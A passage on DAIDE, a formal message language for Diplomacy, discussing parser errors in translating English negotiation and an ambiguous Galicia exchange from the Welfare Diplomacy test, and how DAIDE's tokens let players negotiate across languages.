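One of the errors involved a retreat. Turkey wanted Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied: "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia. In DAIDE, the agreement needs only level 20:

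`PRP (XDO ((ITA AMY SER) RTO BUD))`

The condition is part of the order, because a unit can retreat only if an attack has dislodged it. A bot could check the promise against Italy's orders without interpreting anything.

The parser also sometimes output a made-up move when a player answered a proposal with a short reply such as "Sure" or "Yes, I agree". A DAIDE `YES` has to repeat the whole proposal, which makes conversations long and tedious to read but makes clear exactly what the power has accepted.

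A current language model would presumably read these messages much better than the 2024 parser did. But better reading can't resolve a message that is unclear in itself. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test of cooperation between language models, contains an exchange about Galicia in which it is hard to say whether there was an agreement at all:

| Message | Gist | In DAIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Russia to Austria | Let's make Galicia a demilitarised zone. | `PRP (DMZ (AUS RUS) (GAL))` |
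| Austria to Russia | My army there is purely defensive. | No clear equivalent |
| Russia to Austria | I'm moving an army to Galicia, for defence. | `INS (XDO (…))`, with an order that contradicts the proposal |
| Austria to Russia | I'm moving my army to Ukraine, so Galicia will be demilitarised, as you proposed. | Perhaps `YES (PRP (DMZ (AUS RUS) (GAL)))` |

Austria was also ordering its unit in Vienna into Galicia. If its last message accepted the zone, that order broke the agreement. But Russia had already said it would enter Galicia itself, so Austria could argue that Russia had dropped its proposal. In DAIDE, Austria would have had to send `YES` to accept, so Russia would have known at once whether they had an agreement.

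Austria might prefer the English version for that reason. It lets Austria sound cooperative without accepting anything, which is useful both to a player who plans to attack and to an honest player who hasn't decided yet. A DAIDE player can delay or reply `BWX`, but either response reveals more than a few warm sentences would.

Norman realised that people with no language in common could also negotiate in DAIDE, because its tokens don't depend on English. He put the concepts on a double-sided sheet of paper in English, French, German, Dutch and Italian for face-to-face games. He also told Burgess that the DAIDE Mapper could translate press into languages besides English, so one player could negotiate in English and another in French.
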